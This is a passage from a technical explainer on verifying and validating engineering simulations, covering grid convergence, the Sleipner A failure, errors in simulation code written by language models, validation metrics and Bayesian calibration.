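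p = ln(0.300 / 0.075) / ln 2 = 2

Richardson extrapolation uses this order to estimate what an infinitely fine grid would give:

9.975 + 0.075 / (2² − 1) = 10.000 mm

The estimated error on the finest grid is thus 0.025 mm. The grid convergence index, which Roache proposed, multiplies this estimate by a safety factor, usually 1.25:

1.25 × 0.025 = 0.031 mm

The engineer can report a deflection of 9.975 mm with a numerical uncertainty of 0.031 mm, which will later be part of the validation uncertainty. The numerical uncertainty is small compared with the 0.2 mm from the steel's stiffness, so there is little point in refining the grid further. The index does not cover the clamp's flexibility, because all three grids treat the clamp as rigid.

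The safety factor is a rule of thumb, and the index is not a guaranteed bound on the error. Roache reserves the factor of 1.25 for cases where the observed order matches the formal one, and otherwise recommends a factor of 3, which would give an index of 0.075 mm here.

The match with the formal order is important because three unknowns can nearly always be fitted to three steadily converging results, whether or not the theory applies. A fourth grid would be a real test, and should give 9.994 mm if the theory holds. However, it would require much more computation, since halving the element size in three dimensions produces eight times as many elements.

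Iterative and round-off errors can also spoil the calculation. Roy recommends keeping both at least 100 times smaller than the error from the grid when calculating the observed order. Roache warns that the default stopping rules in commercial fluid dynamics codes are often far too loose.

### Where the estimates fail

Sometimes the grids are too coarse for the theory to apply. Suppose the exact deflection is 10.000 mm, and the method has a first-order error and a second-order error with opposite signs. Three grids could then give 9.800, 10.000 and 10.025 mm. These results seem to converge, with an observed order of 3, an extrapolated value of 10.029 mm and an index of only 0.004 mm. But the finest result is off by 0.025 mm, more than five times the index, and the middle result is exact only because its two errors happen to cancel. The observed order is a warning sign because it is higher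 than the method can achieve. On a fourth grid, the result would fall to 10.019 mm.

In the standard theory of elasticity, the stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner is infinite. The peak stress in a simulation of such a corner therefore keeps rising as the grid gets finer, without converging. The engineer has to model the corner's real rounded shape or choose a different quantity of interest.

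Even quantities that converge may converge slowly near a corner. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, computed the electrical impedance of a metal electrode touching heart muscle, where the electric field is infinite at the electrode's edge. Without extra mesh refinement at the edge, the observed order of convergence was 1.09. The grid convergence index with a safety factor of 1.25 gave a range of 93.5687 to 93.9499 ohms, which ended just below the true value of 93.9503 ohms, while a factor of 3 gave a range that included it.

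Shock waves also reduce the order of accuracy, because the Taylor series behind the formal order assumes a smooth solution. Nominally second-order methods usually become first-order when the solution contains a shock. Smooth manufactured solutions do not test the part of the code that handles shocks, because they never trigger it. Roache's simplest suggestion is to test that part separately on shocks with known solutions, though researchers have since developed manufactured solutions that contain jumps.

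In chaotic flows, such as detailed simulations of turbulence, a tiny change grows until the flow looks completely different. Two grids will never give the same eddies at the same moment, so engineers compare averages over time. These averages have a statistical error, which can easily hide the effect of the grid. The statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the simulated time, so making it ten times smaller takes a run 100 times as long. In some turbulence models the equations also depend on the grid spacing, so refining the grid changes the equations being solved as well as the numerical error.

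When engineers couple two codes, they need to verify the combination as well as each code. Suppose one code computes the air flow over a wing and another computes how the wing bends, and both are second-order in time. If each uses the other's results from the previous time step, the delay adds an error proportional to the step length, and the combination is only first-order. Roache allows testers to save work by checking parts of a code separately, but they then need to know enough about its structure to justify assuming that the parts do not affect each other.

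### The loss of Sleipner A

An error of this kind helped to sink the base of the Sleipner A oil platform in 1991. The hollow concrete base, made of 24 cells each about 12 m across, was to stand on the floor of the North Sea. On 23 August the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering it into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare it for its deck when a cell wall suddenly cracked. Water rushed in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke up on the bottom in 220 m of water (Selby, Vecchio and Collins, 1997, *The Failure of an Offshore Platform*). The total economic loss was about $700 million.

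Investigators traced the failure to a tricell, the small triangular space where three of the round cells meet. The designers had used NASTRAN, a popular finite element program, to calculate the forces in the structure. Their model of the tricell underestimated the shear stresses in the walls by 47%, so the true stresses were almost twice the calculated ones.

The designers then used those stresses to decide how much steel to put in the concrete. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the wall had no stirrups, the steel loops that resist shear, where it failed, because the analysis had seriously underestimated the load. The straight bars across the wall were also too short. If they had been about half a metre longer, or the stirrups had continued further up the wall, the tricell could have withstood about 20 m more water, and the base was only about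 5 m short of its planned depth when it failed.

*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the accident to two simultaneous errors, the inaccurate analysis and the poor arrangement of the steel. Norwegian Contractors confirmed the cause by building and testing eight full-scale sections, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). A more careful finite element analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 m, close to the actual depth of 65 m.

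Code verification would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the designers' model of the tricell, not in NASTRAN. Refining the mesh around the tricell should have revealed the fault, because the shear there would have changed a great deal. A hand calculation might also have revealed it. When water presses evenly on a wall supported at both ends, each end carries half the load, so an engineer can estimate the shear in a few lines. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016), which sets the tricell as an exercise for engineers, notes that experience is often enough to predict where the critical sections will be.

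### Simulation code written by AI

Engineers increasingly ask large language models to write their simulations, and the resulting code often runs but solves the wrong problem. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The team gave three models 220 written requests for simulations in MOOSE, an open-source finite element program that reads its equations and boundary conditions from an input file. Of the files that ran, between 41% and 60%, depending on the model, differed from an expert's version in a way that changed the problem. The figure was 68% for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, but the team ran it with its reasoning mode off, which may have worsened its results.

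Song and colleagues compared the solutions for a subset of the cases, and 56 of the 63 files with these mistakes gave answers more than 1% away from the expert's. Verifying MOOSE itself would not reveal the mistakes, since MOOSE correctly solves whatever equations it receives.

Grid refinement does not reveal it either. Dovelos took a correct solver for the electrode problem, written by Claude Opus 5.5, and made five faulty versions, each with a different one-line bug. One bug left the top boundary insulated when it should have been grounded, which gave 94.16 ohms instead of 93.95. All five versions converged steadily as the grid got finer, so they would all have passed a grid study. A solver written by a smaller model, Qwen 3.8, would also have passed, although its answer was too small by a factor of more than a million. Dovelos notes that testing this solver against a manufactured solution,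 where the right answer is known, would have caught the error.

AI agents can now do some of this testing. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a review, describes an agent that writes the code for manufactured solutions, derives the source terms and runs the convergence studies. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports that automated checks reduced silent failures from 42% to 1.5% over 134 test cases. The checks tested whether the problem was well posed, whether the solution converged and how large its error was.

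An agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 finite element programming tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code most often, in 87.1% of attempts, without being able to run it. But only 49.9% of the tests it wrote accepted correct code and rejected faulty code, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

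The team also let six models run, test and revise their code before submitting it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of producing at least one correct program in three attempts, at 96.5%. All three of its attempts were correct only 77.1% of the time, which is the more useful figure for an engineer who cannot tell which attempts are right.

Hamdi and colleagues then examined 249 runs in which an agent had submitted incorrect code. In 73.1% of them the agent's tests had not covered enough cases, and in 70.3% it had relied on generic consistency checks. Engineers also use such checks, and *FEM-Bench* (2025), an earlier version of the same benchmark, recommends several for AI-written code, such as checking that the forces balance. But the forces on a bracket balance even if its stiffness is wrong. In 28.5% of the 249 runs, the tests contained the same error as the code.

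This suggests having someone else write the tests. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with two agents, one to write the code and one to test it. The tester worked from the specification and could run the program but not read its source code. With Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in the two roles, all three attempts were correct 88.8% of the time, the best result in the study. However, the team had not tried either model as a single agent, so some of the improvement may come from using stronger models.

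A checker that involves no language model is more reliable. Song and colleagues wrote one that reads the equations directly from a MOOSE input file and compares them with the intended ones, without running the simulation. They tested it on 1,313 files in which they had deliberately changed the physics. It flagged 1,286 of them, marked the other 27 as unresolved, and accepted none. It accepted all 962 files that they had rewritten without changing the physics.

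Dovelos's checker tests the answer instead. The solver must supply a voltage field that matches the boundary conditions and a current that conserves charge. By a classical theorem, the energy of the voltage field gives a lower limit for the true impedance, and the energy of the current gives an upper limit. The checker calculates both limits, allowing for rounding, and it caught all five bugs. Dovelos has demonstrated it only on a steady, linear problem, and such limits are much harder to obtain for most of the flows and structures that engineers simulate.

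Both checkers need a correct statement of the problem to compare against. When Song and colleagues had the language models write that statement, some misread the request. The checker then reported a mismatch in correct code, and the models changed it to match their misreading.

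## Testing the model against experiments

A verified program on a fine enough mesh solves its equations accurately, but those equations may not describe the real object correctly. For example, someone has to measure a real bracket to find out how much the bracket model's rigid clamp matters. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can verify simulations with high confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck.

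### What makes a validation experiment different

In an ordinary acceptance test, a manufacturer could hang the load on the bracket and check that the tip sinks by less than 12 mm. If the tip sinks by 10.6 mm, the bracket passes, but a modeller learns little from the result unless someone also recorded the exact load, the dimensions and how the clamp held the bracket. For a rectangular cross-section, for example, the deflection is inversely proportional to the cube of the thickness, so a bracket 1% thinner than its drawing sags about 3% more, or 0.3 mm.

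A validation experiment is run to find out how accurate a model is. *Validation Methodology in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2000) summarises this as "The code is the customer". This purpose can change how the experiment is built. Aircraft designers testing near the speed of sound often prefer wind tunnels with perforated walls, which disturb the flow less than solid walls do. For validation, solid walls can be better because modellers can describe them exactly, while nobody knows precisely how air behaves at a perforated wall.

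Modellers and experimenters should design the experiment together. The modellers know which inputs and boundary conditions the code needs, and the experimenters know which of these they can control or measure. Missing information about these inputs and conditions is the most common reason that published experiments are of little use for validation. The modellers can also run the code in advance to find where to put the instruments, or which conditions are most likely to make its predictions wrong.

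The two teams then have to get their results separately. Oberkampf and Trucano recommend giving the modellers the exact conditions of the experiment but withholding the measurements until they have presented a prediction and an estimate of its error. Otherwise the modellers can too easily adjust the model until it fits, sometimes without noticing. Oberkampf and Trucano report that some analysts ask why they should refine the grid further when the code already agrees with the data. They also advise keeping managers out of the first comparison, because telling managers how far off the other team was can quickly damage teamwork.

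Measuring several quantities helps, since some are much harder to predict than others. Oberkampf and Trucano estimate that, for smooth flow over a simple wing, predicting surface heating takes 100 to 1,000 times as many grid points as predicting the total force to the same accuracy.

### From single effects to the whole system

Engineers can rarely run such a well-controlled experiment on a complete aircraft or reactor. Many of the conditions are impossible to measure, and the test usually has a tight schedule and other purposes. The AIAA guide therefore recommends a hierarchy of simpler experiments. Oberkampf and Trucano show how to build one for a hypersonic cruise missile, using the guide's four basic tiers and adding others where the missile needs them:

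| Tier | What the experiment includes | Example for the missile | What the modellers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit problem | One physical effect and a very simple shape | Hypersonic flow over a simple body | All the important inputs, with a full uncertainty analysis |
| Benchmark case | Two or three effects, on specially made hardware | Flow over a surface that wears away in the heat, made of a simpler material than the real coating | Most of the inputs |
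| Subsystem | Usually three or more effects, on real hardware | The real coating on the missile's metal skin | Some of the inputs |
| Complete system | Everything at once, in realistic conditions | The missile in flight | Very limited data, usually with no uncertainty analysis |

The best data come from the tiers at the bottom of the table, but the decision concerns the whole system at the top. Good agreement at the lower tiers supports a prediction for the whole system only if combining the parts introduces no important new effects.

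The bracket shows how this can fail. Suppose its load is a slow-running motor. Engineers test a sample of the steel, then the clamp, then the bracket with a dead weight on its tip. The model matches all three tests, but none of them includes a rotating load. A weight that makes a light spring sag by 10 mm also bounces on it about five times a second. If the motor turns at 300 revolutions per minute, or five per second, any imbalance pushes the bracket in time with this bounce, and the tip could swing far beyond 12 mm.

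In the missile, the effects can form a loop. Vibration of the skin can change where the airflow becomes turbulent, which changes how much the skin heats up. The heat changes the stiffness of the metal, and so how the skin vibrates. An experiment that holds any of these fixed will miss the loop. Oberkampf and Trucano concede that their approach "rests heavily on linear system thinking", meaning that it builds confidence in the whole from confidence in the parts. They also concede that it is less useful when the coupling between tiers is strong and nonlinear.

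The lower tiers are still worth testing. The model may agree with a whole-system test only because two errors cancel, and testing the parts separately can expose those errors. But engineers need a new hierarchy for each class of operating conditions. Experiments chosen for normal flight would not be enough to validate a simulation of a crash.

### Comparing a prediction with a measurement

Suppose the engineer now runs a validation experiment on the bracket. The model predicted a tip deflection of 9.975 mm, and the gauge reads 10.60 mm. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), now known as VVUQ 20, gives a method for interpreting the difference, which works equally well for a bracket. It subtracts the data D from the simulation result S:

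E = S − D = 9.975 − 10.60 = −0.625 mm

This comparison error has four possible sources:

E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

The engineer wants to know δ_model, the error from wrong or missing physics. The others are the numerical error, the error from incorrect input values, and the error in the measurement. Their actual values are unknown, but the engineer can estimate a standard uncertainty for each:

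| Source | Standard uncertainty | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error, u_num | 0.016 mm | Half the grid convergence index of 0.031 mm, treating the index as two standard uncertainties |
| Inputs, u_input | 0.20 mm | The 2% uncertainty in the steel's stiffness |
| Measurement, u_D | 0.10 mm | The accuracy of the deflection test |

If these errors are independent, the validation uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares:

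u_val = √(0.016² + 0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.224 mm

The modelling error then probably lies within E ± 2u_val, or between −1.07 and −0.18 mm, with a probability of about 95% if the errors follow a bell curve. The whole range is below zero, so the model is too stiff. The difference is 2.8 times the validation uncertainty, so uncertainties in the steel, the mesh and the gauge are unlikely to explain it.

Uncertainty in the steel's stiffness accounts for about 80% of u_val² in this example. Even a perfect gauge would only reduce u_val from 0.224 to 0.201 mm, so an engineer who wants a more precise test should measure the stiffness more accurately.

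The comparison does not show why the model is too stiff. The flexible clamp is the obvious explanation, but a load slightly heavier than recorded would have the same effect. A second gauge next to the clamp could show whether that end rotates. ASME's worked example, a tube with metal fins that exchange heat with the air, has a similar problem where the fins meet the tube. The standard compares the measured heat transfer first with one model, then with another that includes the resistance to heat flow at that joint.

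The errors that contribute to u_val are not always independent. In the finned-tube example, the experimenters calculate the heat transfer from measured temperatures and flow rates, and the simulation can use some of the same readings as inputs. A faulty thermometer then shifts both S and D, and part of its error may cancel when D is subtracted from S. The standard has separate procedures for such cases.

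Whether an error of about 0.6 mm is acceptable is a separate question, which depends on the context of use.

### How a worse experiment can help a model pass

Suppose the engineer had used a cheaper gauge, with a standard uncertainty of 0.30 mm instead of 0.10 mm, and got the same reading. The validation uncertainty would rise to 0.361 mm, and the difference between model and measurement would be only 1.7 times that uncertainty. The range for the modelling error would become −1.35 to +0.10 mm, which includes zero, so the same model would now seem to pass.

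Under an early criterion for validation in fluid dynamics, greater uncertainty made a model easier to validate. Coleman and Stern, whose work Oberkampf and Trucano review, counted a model as validated if the comparison error was smaller than the validation uncertainty. The bracket model's comparison error is 0.625 mm. At about 95% confidence, the validation uncertainty is 0.448 mm with the good gauge, so the model fails, and 0.722 mm with the poor one, so it passes. A modeller could also make the model pass by claiming greater uncertainty about the steel.

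VVUQ 20 gives a range for the error instead of a pass or fail result, which makes the problem easier to see. An engineer who checks only whether the range includes zero will prefer the poor gauge, even though it raises the largest error consistent with the data from 1.07 to 1.35 mm. It also helps to decide before the experiment how large a validation uncertainty would make the test useless.

The opposite mistake is to underestimate the measurement uncertainty, which can make an experimental error look like a fault in the model. This is easy to do because repeating a measurement with the same equipment does not reveal an error that affects every reading equally. Oberkampf and Trucano cite a paper by Youden that lists 15 measurements of the astronomical unit, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun, made between 1895 and 1961. Each new value fell outside the uncertainty range of the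 one before. In Oberkampf and Trucano's own work on three hypersonic wind tunnels, uneven airflow accounted for up to 90% of the estimated uncertainty. They recommend testing the same object in more than one facility where possible.

### Other ways to measure agreement

Many engineers skip these calculations, plot the predictions and measurements on the same graph, and judge the agreement by eye. A presentation at an ASME symposium, *Vvuq Metrics and Applications to Improve Your Research*, aims to end the use of the phrase "The data looks similar". It describes VVUQ 10.30, a standard on validation metrics, as almost complete, but as of March 2026 ASME's list of published documents did not include it.

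There are many metrics to choose from, and they reward different things.

**The area metric** compares whole distributions. It suits products that vary from one to the next, where the model predicts a spread of results. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, define it as the area between two cumulative curves:

d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx

F(x) is the predicted probability of a result no greater than x, and Sₙ(x) is the fraction of the n measurements that are no greater than x. The answer has the same units as the measured quantity, and one measurement is enough to calculate it.

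If the 0.20 mm uncertainty from the steel reflects scatter between brackets, the prediction is a bell curve centred on 9.975 mm. The area between this curve and the single measurement of 10.60 mm is 0.625 mm, equal to the size of the comparison error, because almost all of the curve lies below the measured value. The calculation does not include the gauge's accuracy, so a less accurate gauge does not improve the score.

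The metric should account for errors in the predicted spread as well as the predicted average, but it often fails to. Suppose a large batch of real brackets has an average deflection of 10.60 mm and a standard deviation of 0.50 mm, two and a half times the predicted value. The area is 0.629 mm, barely more than the difference between the averages. Yet the spread matters for safety, because about one in 400 of these brackets would deflect more than 12 mm, compared with practically none if the standard deviation were 0.20 mm.

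Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Application of the Area Metric to Validation Exercises*, found the same weakness in ASME's hollow-beam example. Tests on ten nominally identical beams gave an average deflection of 15.36 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.57 mm. The model's average differed by 8.4%, which was enough to make the area equal to the difference between the averages. They propose moving the predicted curve until the averages match, calculating the remaining area, and adding it to the difference between the averages. For bell curves, this gives:

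d_alt = |μ_S − μ_D| + √(2/π) |σ_S − σ_D|

Here μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, with S denoting the simulation and D the data. The result for the batch of brackets is 0.864 mm, which does reflect the wrong spread.

The area metric also does not depend on the order of the results. Ferson and colleagues give the example of a weather model that has the seasons backwards. Its temperatures over a year could have exactly the right distribution, and therefore an area of zero, even though it predicts summer heat in winter.

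When an uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, Ferson and colleagues represent it as an interval and measure the shortest gap between prediction and data. If the 0.20 mm reflects doubt about one piece of steel, two standard uncertainties give a predicted interval of 9.575 to 10.375 mm. The measured interval with the good gauge is 10.40 to 10.80 mm, so the gap is only 0.025 mm. With the poor gauge the intervals overlap, so the mismatch is zero. VVUQ 20 gave a clear error with the good gauge because, unlike the interval method, it assumes that the steel and the gauge are unlikely to be at opposite extremes at the same time.

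The measure proposed by Ferson and colleagues also gives a perfect score to a prediction so vague that it cannot be wrong. They accept this because they regard accuracy and precision as separate virtues. Anyone using the measure therefore needs to report the width of the prediction along with the score.

**A hypothesis test** asks how surprising the data would be if the model had no error. For the bracket, the test statistic is the same ratio as before:

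z = |E| / u_val = 2.8

If the model were exact, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.5% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, so the test rejects the model. With the poor gauge the figure is 8%, so the model passes. No model is exact, so with sufficiently precise measurements the test will reject every model, including those with errors too small to matter. Oberkampf and Trucano consider hypothesis testing inadequate for validation.

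A better version tests whether the difference exceeds a tolerance based on the intended use, as *Model Validation and Prediction*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2012 report, suggests. The result depends on where the burden of proof lies. If the engineer assumes that the error exceeds the tolerance unless the data show otherwise, a worse experiment makes the model harder to accept. With a tolerance of 1.2 mm, a tenth of the limit, the good gauge gives strong evidence that the error is smaller, with a p-value of 0.005. The poor gauge gives 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

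**A Bayes factor** compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

B = p(data | no modelling error) / p(data | some modelling error)

To calculate it, the engineer has to say how large an error would probably be if there were one. If the possible errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ, then:

B = √(1 + τ²/u_val²) × exp[−(E²/2) × (1/u_val² − 1/(u_val² + τ²))]

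With the good gauge and τ = 0.5 mm, B is about 0.1, so the data favour a modelling error by 10 to 1. With τ = 5 mm, they favour it by only 2 to 1, because that hypothesis assigns much of its probability to large errors that did not occur. A model can therefore get a better Bayes factor because the alternative is implausible. Unlike a hypothesis test, though, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for a model as well as against it.

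The table shows the effect of the gauge on each result, assuming both gauges read 10.60 mm:

| Measure | Good gauge (0.10 mm) | Poor gauge (0.30 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison error divided by u_val | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Range for the modelling error | −1.07 to −0.18 mm | −1.35 to +0.10 mm |
| Area metric, ignoring gauge error | 0.625 mm | 0.625 mm |
| Gap between intervals | 0.025 mm | 0 |
| p-value, assuming no modelling error | 0.005 | 0.08 |
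| p-value, assuming an error of at least 1.2 mm | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| Bayes factor, τ = 0.5 mm | 10 to 1 for an error | 1.6 to 1 for an error |
| Bayes factor, τ = 5 mm | 2 to 1 for an error | 3 to 1 for no error |

Most of these measures improve or stay the same with the poor gauge. The worst error in the range and the test against a tolerance get worse, because both require experimental evidence that the error is small. That requirement is usually the right one for a safety decision.

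*A General Model Validation and Testing Tool* (Vanslette, Tohme and Youcef-Toumi, 2019) shows that the area metric, hypothesis tests and Bayesian model tests are special cases of one general metric. This makes them easier to compare, but an engineer still has to decide what kind of agreement matters. It is best to decide this before seeing the data, because an engineer who chooses afterwards can pick the metric that makes the model look best.

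### Combining many measurements

Most experiments produce more than one number, and checking each separately can miss a pattern. ASME's *Multivariate Metric for Validation* (2024), or VVUQ 20.1, combines them into a single measure that allows for shared uncertainties:

E_mv = √(Eᵀ V⁻¹ E)

Here E is the vector of comparison errors, and V is a matrix with the square of each validation uncertainty on its diagonal. The other entries of V are the covariances between the errors.

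For example, an engineer tests two differently shaped brackets cut from the same steel bar. Each has a validation uncertainty of 0.20 mm, mostly from the steel, and the correlation between the two is 0.9. If both brackets sag 0.20 mm more than predicted, slightly soft steel would explain it. E_mv² is 1.05, below the average of 2 expected for two comparisons with no modelling error. But if one sags 0.20 mm more than predicted and the other 0.20 mm less, the steel cannot explain both, and E_mv² is 20. Checking each bracket separately would not distinguish the two cases, because every error is exactly as large as the uncertainty.

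VVUQ 20.1 divides E_mv by a reference value that depends on the number of comparisons. A ratio below 1 means that the differences are, overall, within the validation uncertainty. *Validation Tools for the Assessment of Modelling Errors* (Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus, 2025) applies the method to the lift, drag and pitching moment of an aircraft wing section at nine angles to the flow, which gives 27 comparisons. They point out that the size of the mismatch depends on the validation uncertainty as well as the ratio. A low ratio can therefore come from a poor experiment, as it can with a single measurement.

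### Whether a model can ever be validated

Some critics say that no amount of testing can validate a model. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the best-known version of this argument in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They were concerned about computer models of groundwater and chemistry that supported public decisions, such as whether to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. At the time, the US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

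If a model is correct, its predictions will match the measurements, but a match does not prove that the model is correct. Concluding that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Different models can give the same output, and errors can cancel. For example, a value for the steel's stiffness that is too low can compensate for treating a flexible clamp as rigid. A mismatch proves that something is wrong, but often not what, because the comparison also depends on assumptions about the inputs and the measurements.

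Oreskes and colleagues add that natural systems are open, meaning that a model never includes everything that could affect the result. They note that engineers would have to mine out a whole region to know the rock's properties at every point in a groundwater model. Conditions can also change after the model is built. They cite a review of five cases in which researchers checked groundwater forecasts years later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, even though such models had often matched past data well.

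Some critics of the word "validated" conclude that experiments can only confirm a model to some degree. The more tests a model passes, and the more varied those tests are, the more probable it is that its basic assumptions are sound. These critics would prefer modellers to describe the fit with experiments as good or poor, because "validated" suggests that the matter is settled and discourages further scrutiny.

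Engineers accept most of the logic. Oberkampf and Trucano write that, strictly speaking, a successful test shows only that a code is "not invalidated", and they quote the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong, but some are useful." They reply that validation, as the AIAA guide defines it, measures how accurate a model is for its intended uses. The bracket model is wrong about the clamp, and an experiment can roughly measure that error, though it can't prove any model true.

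Oreskes and colleagues had already considered a similar reply from engineers working on nuclear waste, who said a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, which in their case was complying with federal regulations. They object that this assumes the regulations are adequate. Another group said it would settle for "engineering confidence" rather than certainty. Oreskes and colleagues call this commendably honest, but expect the public to react very differently to a claim of "engineering confidence" than to a claim that a model is "verified".

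Oreskes and colleagues also disagree with the waste engineers about which tests are worth doing. The engineers argued that testing a model in conditions irrelevant to the regulations wastes money and could lead people to reject a model that is good enough for its job. Oreskes and colleagues reply that success in very different conditions is important evidence that the model has the physics right, and that failures show where its limits are. An engineer who will only ever use the bracket model for one load and one clamp can test it under exactly those conditions, but the case for varied tests is much stronger when the model has to predict something nobody can test.

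The engineers' reply is most convincing for manufactured objects in conditions like those of the experiments. A laboratory can build ten nearly identical beams, measure the steel and the clamps, and repeat the test, which is impossible with an aquifer. The reply is less convincing for a reactor accident or a nuclear weapon in a fire, where the model has to predict behavior in conditions the tests didn't cover, as the groundwater forecasts did.

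Even a test that looks independent may not be. Oreskes and colleagues describe how hydrologists commonly adjust a model to fit one part of their data and then check it against the rest. The check usually fails at first, so they adjust the model again until it fits both parts. By then, they have used all the data for calibration and have none left for testing.

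## Fitting parameters without hiding model error

An engineer can make the bracket model match its test by changing one number. With a Young's modulus of 200 GPa, the model predicted a deflection of 9.975 mm, and the gauge read 10.60 mm. Deflection is inversely proportional to the modulus, so the value that reproduces the measurement is:

200 × 9.975 / 10.60 = 188.2 GPa

The fit is perfect, but the laboratory measured the modulus as 200 GPa with a standard uncertainty of 4 GPa, so the fitted value is about three standard uncertainties too low. It is more likely that the clamp flexes and the fit lowered the modulus to compensate.

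Repeating the test with different loads would not expose the mistake. The deflections from bending and from rotation at the clamp are both proportional to the load, so a model with a rigid clamp and the wrong modulus can match the measurements at every load. It would still predict the wrong deflections for brackets of other lengths.

Whether this matters depends on how the engineer will use the parameter. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) distinguishes physical parameters, which have a true value outside the model, from tuning parameters, which people adjust only to improve the fit. A value of 188 GPa is fine as a tuning parameter for predicting how this bracket sags under other loads, but it is wrong as a physical parameter and would mislead anyone who used it to design another part from the same steel.

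### Kennedy and O'Hagan's method

*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) proposed a way to fit parameters that accounts for error in the model itself. Until then, people had typically adjusted the parameters ad hoc and made predictions with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan wanted predictions that allowed for every source of uncertainty, including what remains in the parameters after fitting, and that corrected for the model error left at the best-fitting values. One of their examples used data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

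They wrote each observation as a sum of three parts:

zᵢ = ρ f(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here zᵢ is the measurement, xᵢ represents the test conditions, such as the load, and θ represents the unknown parameters. The simulator's output is f, and ρ is an unknown scale factor. The function δ is the model discrepancy, and εᵢ is the measurement error. Most later researchers set ρ to 1, according to Sung and Tuo in *A review on computer model calibration*.

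The discrepancy is a function because a model's error can change with the conditions. Nobody knows its shape in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Before any data arrive, the height of the curve at each point follows a bell curve, often centred on zero, and nearby points tend to have similar heights. A common choice for the covariance between two points is:

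cov[δ(x), δ(x′)] = σ² exp[−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)]

The setting σ is the likely size of the discrepancy, and ℓ is the distance over which it changes. The discrepancies at two points ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.61, and those at points 3ℓ apart have almost none. Given the measurements, the probable discrepancy curves lie close together near the data and spread out away from it.

Fitting requires the simulator's output at thousands of values of θ, which is impractical if each run takes hours. Kennedy and O'Hagan therefore used a second Gaussian process as an emulator, a surrogate model that estimates its own uncertainty. The engineer runs the simulator at a limited number of settings, spread evenly over the ranges of x and θ, and the emulator interpolates between them. Its uncertainty is small near those settings and grows with distance from them.

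The calculation combines all of this into a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of unknowns after taking the data into account. If the simulator is fast enough to need no emulator, the engineer picks a trial value of θ, runs the simulator, and subtracts its outputs from the measurements to get a list of residuals r. The probability of those residuals is proportional to:

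|Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r), where Σ = σ²R + σ_ε²I

R contains the correlations between the discrepancies at the test points, σ_ε is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior probability of θ gives the posterior, up to a constant. The settings σ, ℓ and σ_ε are usually unknown too, so they also get priors.

The posterior distribution rarely has a formula, so a computer approximates it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program repeatedly proposes a small random change to the unknowns. It accepts every change that leads to a more probable combination and some that lead to a less probable one. After enough steps, the share of time spent near each combination approximates its posterior probability. When an emulator replaces a slow simulator, the calculation also includes the emulator's covariance.

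The bracket has only one measurement, so an engineer can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the engineer expects a discrepancy of around 0.5 mm in either direction. The mismatch of 0.625 mm then divides in proportion to the variances, which are 0.04 mm² for the steel, 0.25 for the discrepancy and 0.01 for the gauge:

| What the engineer assumes | Modulus (GPa) | Discrepancy (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection test only, no discrepancy | 188.2 ± 1.8 | 0, by assumption |
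| Deflection test and laboratory value, no discrepancy | 190.5 ± 1.6 | 0, by assumption |
| Deflection test and laboratory value, with a discrepancy | 198.3 ± 3.7 | 0.52 ± 0.20 |

The last row is by far the best. The modulus stays close to the laboratory value, and the engineer learns that the model probably underestimates the deflection by about half a millimetre.

### Why data alone cannot separate the two

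That result depends on the laboratory's measurement of the steel. Without it, many pairs of modulus and discrepancy would fit the test exactly, including 180 GPa with −0.48 mm, 200 GPa with 0.63 mm and 220 GPa with 1.53 mm. The calculation would give 188 ± 9 GPa for the modulus and return the engineer's initial assumption for the discrepancy, 0 ± 0.5 mm.

More data would not solve this. If ζ(x) is the true behaviour, then for any value of θ the discrepancy

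δ(x) = ζ(x) − f(x, θ)

gives a perfect fit. With unlimited measurements an engineer would learn ζ exactly over the tested range, but not how to divide it between the simulator and the discrepancy. Statisticians say that θ is not identifiable.

In most Bayesian calculations, enough data will overwhelm the prior, but here the prior on the discrepancy becomes "a permanent fixture" in the result (Plumlee, 2017, *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*). Kennedy and O'Hagan warned in their original paper against treating the fitted values as the true physical values.

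### The simple machine

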